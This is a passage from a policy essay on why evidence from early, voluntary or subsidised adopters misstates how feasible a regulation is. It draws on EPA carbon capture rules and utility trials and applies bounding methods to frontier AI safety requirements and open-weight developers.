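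More trials did not solve the problem either. All 58 utilities had volunteered, out of 882 large ones in the country. When Allcott adjusted for the known differences between the volunteers and the other utilities, the forecast of national savings in the first year fell from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion, and unknown differences could reduce it further.

Choosing utilities at random would have helped more. Results varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen trials would typically have differed from the average of the rest by about 0.15 points. The average of the first ten differed by at least 0.41 points.

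These figures measure savings from a letter, so the size of the error does not carry over to the cost of complying with a rule, and its direction may not either. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites a federal reading program whose average effect was smaller in hand-picked school districts than in all the districts that received funding. Knowing that selection has occurred gives some protection. In simulations of aid programs for migrants, *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) found that policymakers who took results from the most promising places at face value did very badly, while those who allowed for the selection lost less.

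### A law about subsidised plants

Early adopters can also differ from other firms because a government paid them. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the EPA bases its limits on the best system of reducing emissions that has been "adequately demonstrated". The Energy Policy Act of 2005 subsidised cleaner coal technology, but according to the legal news site Mondaq, no technology counts as adequately demonstrated "solely by reason of" its use at plants that received help under the Act.

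Such a clause makes sense because without it, a government could pay one plant to install expensive equipment and then require the same equipment at plants that get no money. Utilities might even refuse the grants, because a success could lead to a stricter limit for the whole industry.

The clause became important in September 2013, when the EPA proposed requiring new coal plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide and store it underground. Republican lawmakers objected that the agency had relied on subsidised projects. Power Magazine reported that Nebraska sued on the same ground in January 2014. According to a summary on JD Supra, the EPA replied that it could not rely on subsidised plants alone but could use them as part of its evidence.

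A companion clause on tax credits caused more trouble, because the word "solely" appears only inside a bracket about levels of emission reduction. Opponents argued that the EPA therefore had to ignore altogether any plant with the credit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported the limits, rejects that reading in *Read My Lips*.

The EPA kept partial capture in its 2015 final rule, and Legal Planet (2015), a law blog, called it the rule's most controversial part. Critics and the agency then argued about Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal plant. The American clause did not apply there, although Canada had subsidised the plant too. One petition claimed that the plant's operating record showed capture was not ready for commercial use. EPA (2016) rejected the petition and found that the plant's performance up to March 2016 supported the rule.

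The 2024 rule went much further, requiring 90% capture by 2032 at coal plants that would keep running long term and at the new gas plants that run most. The other option for existing coal plants was to burn 40% natural gas by 2030, according to AMP (2025), a group of municipal utilities. Supporters pointed to Boundary Dam and to Petra Nova, a Texas project that had received federal money. Columbia Law School argues that experience at these and other projects has reduced costs.

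In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed to repeal the rule. Its main argument would have ended all limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Its fallback argument, according to the energy law program Harvard EELP (2025), was that neither carbon capture nor burning gas in coal plants was adequately demonstrated. According to GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, the EPA repealed most of the rule on 14 September 2026, effective 16 November, based on a new assessment of the best system. EPA (2026) objected that the technology was not available "at the scale and pace required". The agency also proposed to repeal the remaining limits, including partial capture at new coal plants.

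Twenty-one states sued on 1 October (Daly and McDermott 2026, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). The D.C. Circuit had not ruled by 3 November (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

The 2005 clause is a blunt remedy because a subsidy changes what a plant's owner pays for capture equipment but not how much carbon dioxide the equipment removes. A regulator could accept a subsidised plant's emission measurements and add the subsidy back when it estimates costs. If a plant spends $1 billion on capture and receives a grant of $300 million, other plants should expect to pay about $1 billion. The clause allows this calculation but does not require it. It also does not address scale, the EPA's objection in 2026. A handful of plants, subsidised or not, cannot show whether suppliers could equip a whole industry by 2032.

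### Getting evidence from the other firms

A regulator concerned that volunteers are unrepresentative can also collect information from firms that did not volunteer. It could require every firm the rule may cover to report whether it has tried the requirement, how far it falls short and what suppliers would charge to close the gap. In the ten-firm example, honest reports from all ten would raise the estimated mean cost from 3 to 8.25, well above the eventual 5.5. Firms that oppose the rule also have a reason to exaggerate, so measurements and written quotes are better evidence than opinions.

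Compulsory reporting costs money for firms that the final rule may not cover, and the regulator needs legal power to demand answers. The alternative is a voluntary survey, which firms can ignore. In one British survey, 33 of 394 device makers responded.

Reports still describe what firms expect. To see what happens when ordinary firms comply, a regulator could choose by lottery which firms must comply first. It could draw some from each size or type of firm so that the early ones are not all large. In the ten-firm example, the mean cost of three firms drawn at random would typically be about 2.2 away from the true first-time mean, while the three volunteers' mean was 5.25 below it. The SEC staggered its XBRL deadlines by size, which gave small companies more time but made it hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of size.

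The lottery has to be compulsory to work. Evaluators of an American job training program in the 1980s hoped to choose training centres at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed, according to Allcott. Replacing a centre that refuses with a similar one corrects only for differences that the evaluator can see.

Compelling firms to comply early also has drawbacks. The firms drawn first bear an expense that their competitors avoid, and the public waits longer for the others to comply. Some firms will ask for exemptions, and if the regulator grants many, the firms left in the early group will again be those that find compliance easy.

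Lotteries also work badly with very few firms, because a draw of two or three may miss every difficult case. Choosing the test firms deliberately may then be better. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a method for researchers who already know what is likely to make their results fail elsewhere. They choose sites that limit the worst error from that cause. A regulator that expects small firms to struggle could apply the same idea by including some in its trial.

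Rehearsals can produce evidence before any deadline if the regulator records every attempt, including where each firm got stuck and why, as the European supervisors did in their DORA dry run. Firms will reveal failures only if they do not expect punishment, so the regulator has to promise some immunity, and it may then learn of a serious problem that it has agreed not to penalise. Firms may also rehearse for requirements that later change, as they did under DORA.

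Some errors will remain, so a rule can include a revision date. But firms may then hold back good results if they expect a stricter standard, as Puller's monopolist did, or delay investment if they expect a looser one. A regulator can reduce both problems by announcing in advance what evidence would justify a change and how far the limit could move, though this gives up some freedom to respond to surprises.

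The timing of a revision matters as much as its terms. The EPA repealed the 2024 power plant rule more than three years before its first deadline for existing plants, so nobody learned whether those plants could have complied. The repeal therefore rests on a forecast, as the rule did. A review scheduled for after the first deadline could have used compliance results, although a new administration could still have acted sooner.

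### Six of ten developers

Even with good records, a regulator often has to decide before some firms have tried to meet the requirement. It can still state what the evidence rules out.

Suppose a rule will cover ten developers. Six try the requirement, five succeed and one fails. It is tempting to report a success rate of five in six, or 83%, but that assumes that the other four are like the six that tried. If none of the four could meet the requirement, only five of the ten could, or 50%. If all four could, the total would be nine, or 90%. The general formulas are

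lowest share = successes / all firms

highest share = (successes + firms that have not tried) / all firms

The gap between the two bounds is the share of firms that have not tried, here 40%. More trials by the same six developers would not change it. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for data with missing answers.

Additional evidence or assumptions change the range, as the table shows for the same ten developers.

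| What else the regulator knows or assumes | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 90% |
| The four that did not try are no more capable than the six that did | 50% | 83% |
| Inspectors find that two of the four already comply | 70% | 90% |
| Auditors can confirm only three of the five successes | 30% | 90% |

The assumption about capability lowers the top of the range by seven percentage points and leaves the bottom unchanged. Inspecting two more developers raises the bottom by 20 points. The upper limit in every row also depends on the assumption that the developer that failed could never succeed. If it only needs more time, the upper limit is 100%.

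Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. It is narrow enough for a regulator that would accept a requirement half the industry can meet. A regulator that needs 80% should say that the evidence is inconclusive or gather more.

The method can put limits on the share of firms that would pay less than a given amount, but not on the average cost, because there is no ceiling on what a firm might pay. In the ten-firm example, all three volunteers complied for less than 5, so between 30% and 100% of the firms could do so. The eventual share is 40%.

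### Frontier AI has few firms and many untried requirements

The range is narrower when most firms have tried. In SaferAI's study, twelve developers had published a frontier safety framework and six others had promised one but not published it. No developer is known to have tried and failed, so between 67% and 100% of the 18 could publish a framework. The six missing frameworks limit this finding less than its narrow scope does, because publishing a framework is one of the easiest things a law could require.

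Developers chose which requirements to try as well as whether to volunteer, and their choice of requirements may bias the evidence more. They have written safety frameworks, run tests for dangerous abilities and built filters against dangerous requests. They have much less experience with independent audits, or with defences strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. A legislator who builds a law from the existing frameworks will find nearly every measure feasible, because few developers promise what they expect to fail at. Untried measures will look riskier only because nobody has results for them.

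The four tools apply to requirements as well as to firms. A regulator could list the measures it might want, including those that no framework mentions, and ask each developer to rehearse a few of them, chosen by lottery so that developers could not pick the convenient ones. If six developers each rehearsed four measures, twelve measures would get two sets of results each. That is little evidence about each measure, though more than the frameworks provide. A developer may also be a poor judge of a measure it never wanted to adopt.

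Self-reporting also widens the range, because a success that nobody can confirm counts as an unknown. In the table of ten developers, reclassifying two successes this way lowers the bottom of the range from 50% to 30%. Evidence from California's SB 53 should be treated with the same caution because it starts from developers' own accounts. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, Ziosi and colleagues say that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports are useful here because they can contradict a developer's claim that its safeguards work.

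The results also become outdated. If the five successful developers tested last year's models and have since released new ones, the lowest possible share for the new models is zero until someone repeats the tests. The old results may still be a good guide, but relying on them requires a judgment about how much the models have changed. A requirement can become easier or harder to meet. Anthropic's filters became far cheaper to run within one generation, while its quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer show that a model was safe.

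Revision would work better if it depended on the models rather than a fixed calendar. For example, evidence could expire whenever a developer had increased its computing power by some multiple. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already used such multiples to decide when to test again. This approach would require more testing, and some laboratory trials take longer than the gap between models. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that California must prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, results would go out of date even faster.

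### Developers that the early evidence leaves out

The number of frontier developers is small partly because of where lawmakers set the threshold. If a rule covered the original ten and 40 smaller developers that had never tried the requirement, the share able to comply could be anywhere from 10% to 98%, and the regulator could no longer learn much from the five successes.

Small developers may find the same requirement harder to meet because much of its cost is fixed. Writing a framework or hiring an auditor takes roughly as much work for a company with 50 staff as for one with 5,000. In the British estimates for connected devices, the cost relative to turnover was about eleven times as high for a small manufacturer as for an average one. But small companies filing in XBRL paid much less than the SEC had forecast, because specialist firms did the work for them. AI safety services could develop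 in the same way, but a regulator cannot count on it. A later deadline for small developers would give the regulator time to see whether prices fall. In the meantime, though, a small company might build a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying one that a larger company has released.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, cannot use some safety measures however much they spend. They cannot filter requests or monitor for misuse when people run the models on their own computers, and they cannot recall a model once others have copied it. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless after publication. If a developer that keeps its weights private finds these measures cheap and effective, that is not evidence that an open-weight developer could use them.

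Applying the same rule to open and closed models would in practice forbid open release of the models it covers. Some people would welcome that, since nobody can repair a dangerous model after it is openly released. Others value open models because outsiders can study them and small companies can build on them. Early compliance data cannot settle that disagreement, and a regulator should not settle it by accident by relying on evidence from one kind of developer.

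If open release is to remain legal, the regulator needs requirements that open-weight developers can meet, and most of those apply before the model is published. One candidate is testing what the model can do with its safeguards deliberately removed, because users will be able to remove them. A rehearsal with several open-weight developers would show what such a test costs and whether different testers get the same result.
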